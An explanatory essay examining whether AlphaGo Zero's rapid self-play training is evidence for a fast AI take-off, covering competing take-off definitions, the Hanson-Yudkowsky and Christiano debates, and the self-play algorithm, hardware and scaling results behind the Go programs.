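# Does fast self-improvement in games imply a fast take-off in general AI?

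## The argument and the terms it uses

AlphaGo Zero is a computer program built by the AI company DeepMind to play Go, a board game in which two players place black and white stones to surround territory. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described it in October 2017. The program started from random moves and trained only by playing against itself, without any human games to study. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against an earlier DeepMind program, which had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

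Some writers on the future of AI took those three days as evidence about how quickly AI would go from roughly human abilities across the board to abilities far beyond any person's. A program had crossed the whole range of human skill at Go, from beginner to champion, in less than a week, and these writers suspect that general AI will cross the range of human ability about as abruptly. Critics reply that Go has fixed rules and a definite score, which the world at large lacks, so progress in Go is little evidence about progress in general AI. The question is still open. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list three main points on which forecasters disagree: how fast capabilities will improve, how far current methods can go, and how quickly society would put the results to use.

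### Learning by self-play

In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward that measures how well things went, and adjusts its own settings to make the actions that led to high rewards more likely. In supervised learning, the usual alternative, the program learns to copy the recorded decisions of human experts. Silver and colleagues avoid such records because they are expensive and may be unreliable or unavailable, and because a program that copies experts may not improve beyond their level. A program that learns from its own results does not have this limit in principle, but it needs a great many results, and something has to score each one.

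Self-play meets both needs when the task is a game. In self-play, a program learns by competing against copies of itself in games or other contests. The opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner, so the two are always evenly matched, and no human has to play the millions of rounds. The rules alone determine who wins each game, and the training software records +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

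To play that many games, the computer needs a simulator, a program that computes the result of each action so that the computer can practise without acting in the real world. A Go simulator is short and exact. It places a stone, removes any surrounded stones, and produces the next position. Simulators for aircraft and weather are only approximate, so a system that practises on them may learn habits that fail in reality.

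The score in Go is a verifiable reward, which is a training signal that comes from an automatic check rather than human judgement. Other examples are the output of a proof checker, a program that checks a mathematical proof line by line, and the result of a software test, which code either passes or fails. A teacher's mark on an essay does not qualify, because another teacher might give a different mark and each would need ten minutes to read the essay.

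A task is a closed domain when people know its rules in full, a computer can simulate its situations exactly and with little computation, and nobody can dispute the score. Go and chess are closed domains, but running a hospital isn't, because nobody can write down all the rules by which patients fall ill and recover, and a doctor and an accountant may disagree about what running it well means.

### General AI and the several meanings of "fast"

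AlphaGo Zero plays one game, whereas Sarma and colleagues define general AI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people do, across a wide range of fields. Surveys of experts often use a stricter definition, under which machines must outperform humans at every task. The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey that the RAND review cites, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116. Other forecasting methods now give much earlier dates, but the gap between those two medians shows why it is risky to compare forecasts that use different definitions.

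Take-off is the transition from roughly human-level general AI to AI far beyond human level. A fast take-off means one that lasts months or less, unless an author sets another threshold, as authors often do. Some authors measure something other than duration.

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the speed of a take-off by how long it takes a system to go from roughly human level to vastly exceeding the intelligence of all humanity combined. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, he calls a take-off slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. A three-month take-off, which most people would consider fast, is therefore moderate in his terms. He based these categories on what people could do in the time available. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a 2020 survey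 of the competing usages, explains that in his view a slow take-off would give governments time to react and developers time to test each stronger system before building the next. A take-off of a few days would be too short for either.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defines take-off speed by the growth of the world economy instead. In a slow take-off, world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast take-off, the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Output takes about 23 years to double at 3 per cent annual growth, four years at about 19 per cent, and one year at 100 per cent. Christiano's "slow" therefore includes a world in which the economy already grows several times faster than it does today. His test concerns warning, meaning whether weaker AI will have visibly transformed the economy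 before the strongest AI arrives. The research group AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for similar jumps, where output doubled in some number of years without an earlier doubling in four times that number. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and none since, so even the Industrial Revolution was slow by this standard.

The economist Robin Hanson asks about relative speed, namely whether one small system could improve so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world combined. He has argued that machine intelligence could make world output double within months, and *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* warns that it is inaccurate to describe him as expecting slow progress in AI. But he expects many firms and countries to share the gains, with no single project far in front. A study published by the foundation Open Philanthropy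 uses an earlier starting point than the other definitions. It measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

Under these definitions, the same future can count as both a fast and a slow take-off. Suppose AI doubles world output over four years, and a single system then goes from human level to far beyond it in a week. This is a fast take-off under Bostrom's scheme and a slow one under Christiano's test. The three days of AlphaGo Zero are clock time for a single program, so they are most directly relevant to Bostrom's measure. They have almost nothing to do with world output, because playing Go well does not enlarge the economy. Their relevance to Hanson's question depends on an argument that he had been having since 2008.

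### The debate of 2008

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether generally intelligent AI would be able to improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought it would, and he stressed the importance of architecture, the basic design of a mind. Hanson thought that accumulated detail mattered more. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s with the aim of using better tools to make better tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team had not displaced any rivals. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that a large community of builders and users accumulates the small ones over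 time. Go was a good test of these views because human players had spent centuries accumulating the kind of detailed knowledge Hanson had in mind, and AlphaGo Zero outplayed the strongest of them without using any of it.

### The premises

Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, presented the program as "an element of evidence" for his side. That is a modest claim, and a reader can grant it while still thinking a fast take-off unlikely. To get from Go all the way to a fast take-off takes a longer chain of steps, which looks like this when written out:

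- P1. In closed games, programs have passed from novice to superhuman play in days.
- P2. This shows how fast capability can grow, and not merely how long a final training run lasts.
- P3. General intelligence, like skill at Go, needs a few simple methods and not a great many separate parts.
- P4. The conditions that made games fast also hold for the tasks that matter, or else skill learned where they hold carries over to the tasks where they do not.
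- P5. AI research is one of these tasks, so gains in AI ability feed back into further gains.

The conclusion is that AI near human level will be far beyond it within months or less.

P1 is documented for Go, but the rest of the argument is interpretation. Silver and colleagues conclude from P1 only that reinforcement learning can reach superhuman level without human examples, even in a very hard domain.

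P2 depends on the difference between the length of a training run and development time. A training run is one continuous process that turns an untrained or partly trained model into a finished one, and for AlphaGo Zero it took three days. Development time is the calendar time in which researchers, across many systems and training runs, raise the best performance on a task. Yudkowsky also cites a development time. By his account, it took two years to go from programs that had never come close to beating a professional to programs so strong that their makers no longer bothered with the contest. Both spans are short by the standards of human learning, but they lead to different conclusions. A three-day take-off in general AI would be fast even by Bostrom's definition, while a two-year take-off would be too slow to meet even the looser threshold of months.

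P3 concerns what a general mind consists of. If a few learning methods can produce skill in every field, then a team that finds the last missing method might gain all of those skills at once. But if each field needs its own large stock of components and know-how, progress in one does little for the others, and a program that quickly gets good at Go supplies only one of the thousands of tools a general mind needs.

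P4 could be true in either of two ways. Engineering, medicine and business may turn out to have good enough simulators and automatic checks. Or they may not, but a system trained on mathematics, programming and games may get better at them anyway. Transfer is improvement on tasks that a system was never trained on, as a result of training on others. AlphaGo Zero by itself is not evidence of transfer, since it played only Go.

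P5 introduces recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round. Much depends on the loop's generation time, which is how long each round takes. People disagree about where such a loop begins. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* summarises the view of the engineer Eric Drexler, who treats self-improvement as a matter of degree. At one end of his range, the entire world works to improve a system. At the other, a single system improves only itself, with hardly any outside help. Ordinary technology already falls somewhere in this range, because engineers use computers to design computers. Sarma and colleagues regard how much AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant early indicator of rapid gains, and they want the leading AI companies to track it.

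The direct version of the argument uses P1 to P4. People keep doing the research, and AI becomes superhuman at one important task after another, the way it did at Go. The recursive version adds P5 but needs only a weaker form of P4. P4 then has to hold mainly for AI research, because a system that became superhuman at AI research could work on finding methods for the other tasks. Someone who thinks medicine and politics will never resemble a board game may therefore reject the direct version and still have to worry about the recursive one.

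### Who accepts what

Yudkowsky accepts all five premises, with varying confidence and for different reasons. In 2008 he rested most of his case on P5. After AlphaGo Zero he also put forward the direct version, writing that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He cites the simplicity of the program as evidence for P3. On P4, he grants that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero is clearly not a general AI. But he argues that anyone who expects the open world to hold back a fast learner must assume that it is full of facts that even such a learner cannot pick up quickly. He wants that assumption written down so that people can watch for evidence against it.

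Hanson accepts P1 but rejects P3, which he and Yudkowsky argued about again in 2017. His rejection of P5 is qualified. In the 2008 posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he describes cycles in which tools help to improve other tools, and counts them among the sources of economic growth. He adds that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, his view of intelligence could change if he saw examples of big, lumpy innovations, ones that make a large difference to a system's performance all at once. Drexler also disagrees with Yudkowsky about P3. He expects future AI to be modular, with separate systems that do individual tasks better than any single system that does them all.

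Christiano mainly disputes P2. He attributes the sudden progress in Go to money and staff, because hardly anyone had invested in the problem before a large laboratory took it on, and he does not expect general AI to be neglected in the same way when it is developed. He accepts a form of P5, in which AI gradually takes over AI research and each doubling of its output comes sooner than the last. He has granted that progress would be extremely fast if AI improved AI the way DeepMind's programs improved at board games. But he thinks it more likely that systems that are mediocre at improving AI will arrive years before systems that are great at it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls him the heir to Hanson's side of the debate and reports that he still gives a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance.

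## How self-play gives a program centuries of practice in days

Most of the evidence that programs have gone from novice to superhuman play in closed games within days (P1) comes from AlphaGo Zero and a few programs that followed it. AlphaGo Zero's training method is simple enough to describe in full, and the details explain why it improved so quickly.

### The network and the search

AlphaGo Zero uses one neural network, which is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable parameters. As Silver and colleagues describe it, the network takes a board position as input and gives two outputs. One is a list of probabilities for the 362 possible moves, namely the 361 points of the board and a pass. The other is a win estimate, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. In symbols:

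(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the current position and the seven before it, θ is the set of parameters, p is the list of move probabilities, and v is the win estimate for the player to move. Training starts with random parameters, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move, the program runs a tree search, which uses the rules of Go to try out possible continuations. Each search runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position once, and the program adds the win estimate to the running average for every move along the line.

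At each position on the way, the simulation takes the move a with the highest value of Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

U(s, a) = k × P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average win estimate from all the simulations that have gone through move a. P(s, a) is the probability that the network gave the move before any search. N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and Σ_b N(s, b) is the total for all moves b available in that position. The constant k sets how much the search explores. So Q favours moves that have turned out well, and U favours moves to which the network gave a high probability but which the search has hardly tried.

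Suppose k is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations from some position. Move A has a network probability of 0.5, 80 visits and an average of 0.10, so it scores 0.10 + 0.5 × 10 / 81, or about 0.16. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 4 visits and an average of 0.05, so it scores 0.05 + 0.1 × 10 / 5, or 0.25. The next simulation goes to B, even though B's average is lower. If B then does badly, its average falls and the search returns to A. If B does well, the search gives it more of the remaining simulations.

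When the search is over, the program turns the visit counts into a new list of move probabilities, π:

π(a) = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s, b)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ controls how random the choice of move is. For the first 30 moves of a training game, τ is 1 and the program picks each move with a probability proportional to its visits, which makes the games vary. After that, τ is close to zero and the program plays the move with the most visits. The program also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that every legal move has some chance of being tried.

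The search usually finds much stronger moves than the network does by itself. Silver and colleagues measured the difference on the Elo scale, a rating system in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Their fully trained network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move.

### How the network learns from the search

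Because the search plays better than the network, its choices can serve as examples for the network to copy. After each training game, the software stores every position s along with the search probabilities π for that position and the final result z, +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce a quantity known as the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

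The term (z − v)² penalises wrong win estimates. If the network gave a position 0.9 and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.9)², or 3.61. An estimate of −0.9 would have given 0.01. The middle term is smallest when the network's probabilities p match the search's probabilities π. If the search put 80 per cent of its visits on a move to which the network had given 10 per cent, that move adds 1.84 to the loss. It would add 0.18 if the network had also given it 80 per cent. The last term multiplies ‖θ‖², the sum of the squares of all the parameters, by a small constant c, 0.0001. It keeps the parameters small, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual games.

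Each update uses 2,048 positions, drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After every 1,000 updates, the new version of the network plays 400 games against the best version so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55 per cent of them. The best version then plays the next 25,000 training games. At that rate, the three-day run's 4.9 million games make about 196 rounds. In each round the network learns to match a search that plays better than the network alone, and the improved network then makes the next search stronger.

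A program that learns from its own evaluations can still learn something new, because the rules of Go supply information that the network did not have. Near the end of a game, many simulations reach finished positions, which the simulator can score exactly. The network can therefore learn to evaluate late positions correctly while its evaluations of early ones are still poor. Searches that start a little earlier in the game can then use these reliable late evaluations, and accuracy can spread back towards the opening.

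### Why the opponent should be equally strong

A beginner who played only against a champion would lose every game, whatever moves they made, so the results would not show which moves were better. Games against a much weaker player have the same problem, because the learner always wins.

In information theory, the result of a game that either side is equally likely to win carries one bit of information, the most a win-or-loss result can carry. If the learner has only a 1 per cent chance of winning, the result carries about 0.08 bits on average, so the learner would need about twelve such games to get as much information as from one even game. Self-play keeps the two sides evenly matched, so each result carries close to one bit at every stage of training, and nobody has to arrange a series of harder and harder exercises.

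Playing an equally strong opponent does not always make a program better. In some games strategy A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain that a program may then keep beating its latest version without making real progress. They were training AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the war game StarCraft II, and they replaced plain self-play with a league. AlphaStar's main players met many past versions as well as themselves, and most often the versions that tended to beat them. Other players in the league were trained only to find weaknesses. In a smaller comparison, plain self-play produced highly rated players, but they were more likely to lose the ability to beat earlier versions.

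OpenAI, another AI company, used a simpler remedy for OpenAI Five, its program for the team video game Dota 2. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the newest version played against itself in 80 per cent of training games and against older versions in the rest. Such remedies turned out to be unnecessary in Go. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the swings and forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect.

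### How well the programs played

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played greedily for captures, much as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. After 36 hours, it overtook the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on records of human games. It correctly predicted 54 per cent of professionals' moves, compared with 49 per cent for the self-taught network, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. In a separate 40-day run, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself. It then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program with the same design that had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

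AlphaZero applied almost the same algorithm to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, except for the amount of random noise in the search. AlphaZero overtook the chess champion program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi champion program Elmo after less than two. In matches of 100 games, the fully trained versions beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60–40. Each game needed its own training run from scratch, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the network trained for shogi cannot play Go well.

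The video games took longer. After learning from human games, a first version of AlphaStar trained in its league for 14 days and beat two professionals 5–0 each in December 2018. The version that Vinyals and colleagues describe trained for 44 days and reached a rating above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players, though that does not put it above the very best. OpenAI Five trained for ten months before it beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0 in April 2019, in a version of the game limited to 17 of its 117 characters. So P1 is true as stated for the board games, but in the more complicated video games the same general approach took weeks or months.

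### Chips for playing and chips for training

Popular accounts often give the wrong impression of how much hardware the self-play took. The finished AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's own chips for running neural networks) to play a match. Yudkowsky opens his post by saying that the program "uses 4 TPUs" and mentions the three days of self-play in the same sentence, so a reader could easily conclude that four chips did all three days of work.

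These programs needed far more hardware to train than to play. AlphaGo Zero used 64 graphics processors (GPUs) just to update its network, and more machines to play the training games. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to play training games and another 64 to update its network, according to the 2017 paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues. Like AlphaGo Zero, it played its matches on a single machine with four TPUs. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), each player in the first AlphaStar's training league used 16 TPUs, while the finished program could run on one desktop GPU.

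The difference exists because a match is one game, while training runs thousands of games at once. Published figures let us estimate how many. Berner and colleagues put a typical game of Go at 150 moves. At AlphaGo Zero's 0.4 seconds per move, such a game takes a minute, so its 4.9 million training games would take about 9.3 years if played one after another. To finish them in three days, it must have played more than 1,100 at a time. AlphaZero played 21 million training games of Go in 34 hours at 0.2 seconds per move, which works out to about 5,100 simultaneous games, or roughly one for each of its 5,000 self-play chips.

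That 34-hour figure is from the first report of AlphaZero. DeepMind described the final version in *Science* in 2018. According to VentureBeat, that version trained for 13 days on Go. The times for chess and shogi stayed at about 9 and 12 hours.

### Converting games into years

Practice time is how long a human would need to play through the experience a program trained on. If a game of Go takes a person one hour, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games would take about 560 years of nonstop play, or about 1,700 years at eight hours a day.

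The result depends heavily on the assumed length of a game. In AlphaGo Zero's 100-game match, each side had two hours plus extra time, so a game could last more than four hours. At four hours per game, the three-day run would amount to about 2,200 years of nonstop play.

The video games run on a clock, so we can measure practice in years without making any assumptions. Each AlphaStar agent played up to 200 years of StarCraft II in 14 days. OpenAI (2019) reported that OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2.

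| Training run | Calendar time | Experience | Unbroken practice time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | 3 days | 4.9 million games | 560 years |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run | 40 days | 29 million games | 3,300 years |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million games | 5,000 years |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million games | 2,700 years |
| AlphaZero, Go (2017 report) | 34 hours | 21 million games | 2,400 years |
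| AlphaStar, first version | 14 days | One player's share of the league's games | Up to 200 years |
| OpenAI Five | 10 months | Games between its own versions | 45,000 years |

The board-game rows assume one hour per game. By this measure, a chess program that trained for nine hours had more practice than the Go program that trained for 40 days. OpenAI Five trained for by far the longest and had the most practice.

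### Throughput and sample efficiency

In 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero played as many games as a person could play in 4.9 million hours, which is about 68,000 times as fast. Most of the gain came from playing about 1,130 games at once. The rest came from playing each game 60 times as fast as a person would, in a minute rather than an hour.

OpenAI Five is a more extreme case, because its training games ran at about half the speed of human games. Berner and colleagues slowed them down so that the same machines could run slightly more than twice as many games at once. The program still collected 250 years of experience per day, which at half speed takes about 180,000 simultaneous games.

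"Centuries of practice in days" describes throughput, the amount of experience a system gathers per calendar day. Fifty members of a Go club can play 25 games at once, but each member learns mainly from his or her own game. In AlphaGo Zero, all of the games feed into the same parameters, so what the program learns from one game improves its play in every later one. This is an advantage over human learners, and Yudkowsky is right to count it, because people would have to respond to a take-off in calendar time. But the advantage depends on a simulator that can run in thousands of copies.

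Running more games in parallel also has diminishing returns. Berner and colleagues increased the number of moments of play used in each update from about 123,000 to 983,000 and enlarged the hardware to match. This eightfold increase made early training only about 2.5 times as fast. They suspected that the gain would be larger later in training, when improving at the game becomes harder.

The programs do badly on sample efficiency, the amount of skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience. A professional who plays five serious games of Go every day plays about 55,000 over a 30-year career. AlphaGo Zero played about 90 times as many in its short training run and more than 500 times as many in its long one. If it played at a steady rate, it had played about 2.4 million games, or some 45 careers' worth, when it surpassed the program that beat Lee Sedol. The ratio is much worse for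 Dota 2, where OpenAI Five trained on about 20,000 times as much experience as a person who needs 20,000 hours to become a professional.

The programs ended up stronger than the humans in this comparison, so part of the extra experience went into skill that no person has. But they also needed far more games than a person does to reach human level, for several reasons.

Self-play programs need so many games partly because each game teaches them little. Wu (2019) observes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that the network's estimate of who will win is trained on only one noisy, win-or-loss result per game. A game may contain 150 decisions, most of them good, and the result does not show which one was the mistake, so the network has to average over many games before the bad move stands out. A human player who loses, by contrast, can look back and see where the trouble began.

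People also do not start from nothing. A beginner at Go already knows what it means to surround something, to plan ahead and to give up a small thing for a larger one, and can read books and ask a teacher. For example, human players learn the ladder, a capturing sequence that may run diagonally across the entire board, in one of their first lessons, because a teacher can explain it in a minute. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in training, when it already handled many subtler ideas.

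The learning method also wastes experience. Each update changes the parameters only slightly. Berner and colleagues found that trying to save on games in Dota 2 by training on each one several times hurt learning. Using each piece of data two or three times could make learning half as fast, and using it eight times could stop the program from becoming competent at all. Their final system used each piece about once. OpenAI wrote at the time that the power of these algorithms "comes at the cost of massive amounts of experience", which could be impractical outside a game or simulation.

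AlphaGo Zero compares more favorably with the whole human Go tradition than with a single player. Silver and colleagues write that humanity built up its knowledge of Go from millions of games over thousands of years. AlphaGo Zero also played millions of games, with no teachers or earlier players to learn from, so it needed about as much play as the entire tradition to match and then surpass human knowledge of the game. A modern professional needs only a tiny fraction of that play because professionals learn from what earlier players discovered. When Yudkowsky writes of "centuries of human-style learning in 3 days", he is comparing the program with the tradition. That comparison is fair for a program that starts from zero, but humans took centuries partly because they had other things to do and news of good moves travelled slowly.

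### What the calendar time depends on

If the three days were mainly a result of throughput, the same method should take much longer on less hardware, and it did. Two groups soon built their own versions. Facebook's ELF OpenGo ran on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, while Leela Zero ran on volunteers' computers over the internet and trained for several years. All of these projects used nearly the same algorithm, so most of the difference between days and years came from the number of chips, along with some software faults that slowed the first part of Leela Zero's run.

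Better methods can reduce the hardware a program needs. Wu's program KataGo also began with random play and used no human games, but it overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. That is about 1.4 years of work for a single GPU, roughly a fiftieth of the 74 or so years that ELF OpenGo took. By Wu's rougher estimate, KataGo was also about ten times as efficient as Leela Zero. He puts AlphaZero's main Go run at about 41 years on a single TPU. The true total may be higher, because 5,000 chips running for all of the 13 days that VentureBeat reports would add up to nearly 180 years.

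KataGo's improvement came from many moderate changes. Wu measured six of them by leaving each one out of a two-day training run and checking how much longer the program took to reach the same rating.

| Change in KataGo | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and the owner of each point | 1.65 times |
| Letting every part of the network use information from the whole board | 1.60 times |
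| Go-specific inputs, such as whether a ladder works | 1.55 times |
| Full searches on some moves only, and quick ones on the rest | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Trying unlikely moves more often, without teaching the network to play them | 1.25 times |

These multiply to a factor of about nine. Wu considers this an underestimate because several of the changes were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. He attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering.

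The largest item in the table addresses the shortage of information in each game. In Go, the result follows from the score, and the score follows from who owns each of the 361 points at the end. KataGo trains its network to predict all of these. If the prediction for one corner is wrong, the correction applies to that corner, so training doesn't have to locate the error from the loss of the game alone. The search change provides more games to train on. A quick search plays slightly worse but finishes games sooner, which produces more results for the same amount of computing.

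Two of Wu's six changes depend on knowledge about Go. AlphaGo Zero showed that a program can do without such knowledge, but Wu found that the Go-specific changes together made learning about two and a half times as fast. AlphaZero had also learned Go less efficiently because it was designed to be general. A Go position can be rotated and reflected without changing its meaning, so AlphaGo Zero could train on eight versions of each one. Silver, Hubert and colleagues left this out of AlphaZero because the rules of chess and shogi are not symmetrical. AlphaZero trained on more than four times as many games of Go as the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, but won only 60% of their games against each other.

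KataGo saved a lot of computing power, but its main run still needed 4.2 million games, almost as many as AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, or about 480 years of practice by the same conversion. Someone with a single GPU could now train a program to the level of a strong amateur in days, yet no version of the method came near the few thousand games that a talented child needs. Later work on KataGo mostly went into more training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study of ways to exploit the program's weaknesses, reports that the original run took the equivalent of 513 days on a single GPU, while the strongest networks of 2022 took more than 15,000, about 29 times as much.

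Calendar time also depends on the size of the problem. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this with Hex, which has the same rules on a board of any size. Two players take turns placing pieces, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and compared them with a program that plays perfectly at all these sizes.

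He found that adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by seven. On the largest board, his fastest program reached perfect play in a little under three hours on a single consumer graphics card. Between random and perfect play on a given board, a tenfold increase in computing power added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's computing power won roughly two games out of three. Ratings also rise with the logarithm of computing power in other board games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar findings by Neumann and Gros for Connect Four and Pentago.

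Jones looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might indicate that a network had learned some key idea, and found none. Strength rose smoothly with computing power and fell smoothly with board size, so he could predict the results on large boards from the results on small ones. He cautions that this may be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules. If the pattern holds more widely, AlphaGo Zero's speed can be explained without any sudden leap in what the program had learned. Its strength could have risen smoothly with computing power and still looked abrupt to human observers, because thousands of chips did the training in three days.

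Jones also found that using more computing power in training can reduce the amount needed during play. On the 9 by 9 board, ten times as much training let the program reach the same strength with about one fifteenth of the search. This helps explain how a program trained on thousands of chips can play superhuman Go on four chips.

If the sevenfold rule held beyond the boards that Jones tested, going from 9 by 9 to 13 by 13, which is four steps, would multiply the compute needed by about 2,400. Training that took three hours on the smaller board would take the same graphics card about 300 days on the larger one. A laboratory with several hundred cards might still finish in days if it could run enough games in parallel and use all the results.

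## How long the training took and how long the research took

AlphaGo Zero's three days were the length of one training run, which was short mostly because thousands of games ran in parallel. In P2, those three days serve as evidence about how fast capability can grow in the world at large. Paul Christiano rejected that inference in a 2018 essay on take-off speeds. He agreed that machine-learning systems usually go from very poor to very good within days of training. But he thought the training curve was almost irrelevant to take-off, because take-off depends on how much better a new system is than the one people could have trained six months earlier.

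A program trained from scratch passes through every level of skill below its final one. Suppose a laboratory has a chess program of grandmaster strength and trains a new one that is slightly stronger. The new program begins with random moves, so it goes from novice to grandmaster in a few days, even though the best program in the world has hardly improved. People outside the laboratory never see the half-trained versions, so how much warning they get depends on the gaps between finished systems.

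Christiano expects economic incentives to keep those gaps small. If some sum of money would buy an AI able to take over the world, then half that sum, spent six months earlier, would probably have bought one able to transform the economy. Whoever built the weaker system would have made enormous profits during those six months, so he expects somebody to build it.

### Two curves for Go

Progress in Go can be plotted as a training curve, which tracks one program as it trains, or as a development curve, which tracks the best programs of successive years. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, played at a beginner's level after three hours of training, and surpassed the program that beat Lee Sedol after 36 hours. The development curve uses Silver and colleagues' ratings of four DeepMind programs on a single Elo scale, and starts from Christiano's estimate of about 2,000 for earlier programs.

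| Date | Program | Elo | Gain per six months since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Best programs of the time | About 2,000 | – |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo, as it beat the European champion Fan Hui | 3,144 | About 170 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo, as it beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 | About 710 |
| January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | About 670 |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | 5,185 | About 220 |

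By Christiano's test, AlphaGo Zero was one of the smaller advances. It was rated 327 Elo points above AlphaGo Master, which implies odds of between six and seven to one in its favor, and its 89 wins in 100 games against Master are fairly close to that. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero had passed DeepMind's program of March 2016 but not Master, its program of January 2017. DeepMind reported that the larger version of AlphaGo Zero took 21 days to match Master.

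Progress was still fast when measured over the research period. Between October 2015 and October 2017 the best rating rose by about 1,000 points a year, roughly five times the rate Christiano gives for the years before. His distinction between training time and research time therefore rules out the three days of training as evidence, but he also had to explain the two-year burst of progress.

### The dispute over the trend

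Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about that burst in September 2021. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo should have surprised anyone who expected smooth progress. Christiano said it had not surprised him much and tried to estimate how far ahead of schedule it was.

Christiano first measured progress in handicap stones, the extra stones that a weaker player may place on the board before the game begins. Go programs gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and in 2012 the best of them played at the level of a 4- or 5-dan amateur, a strong club player. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones better than that, including one stone from more computing power during play, which was close to the trend. The best later version gained another eight stones or so, which put it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. Christiano attributed about three of these to computing power and suggested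 that the program was six years early.

He then redid the estimate in Elo. He put AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, though the ratings he used were those of AlphaGo Zero. Programs had previously improved by about 200 points a year.

- 3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years' worth of progress
- 16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule, since only five years had passed
- 11 − 2 = 9 years, because at least two years of the lead came from better hardware during play

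Ratings from self-play also tend to exaggerate differences at the top of the scale, so he lowered the estimate to between seven and nine years. He then revised it to a best guess of about ten years. He had been willing to grant five at the start of the discussion, and he admitted that ten was a lot bigger.

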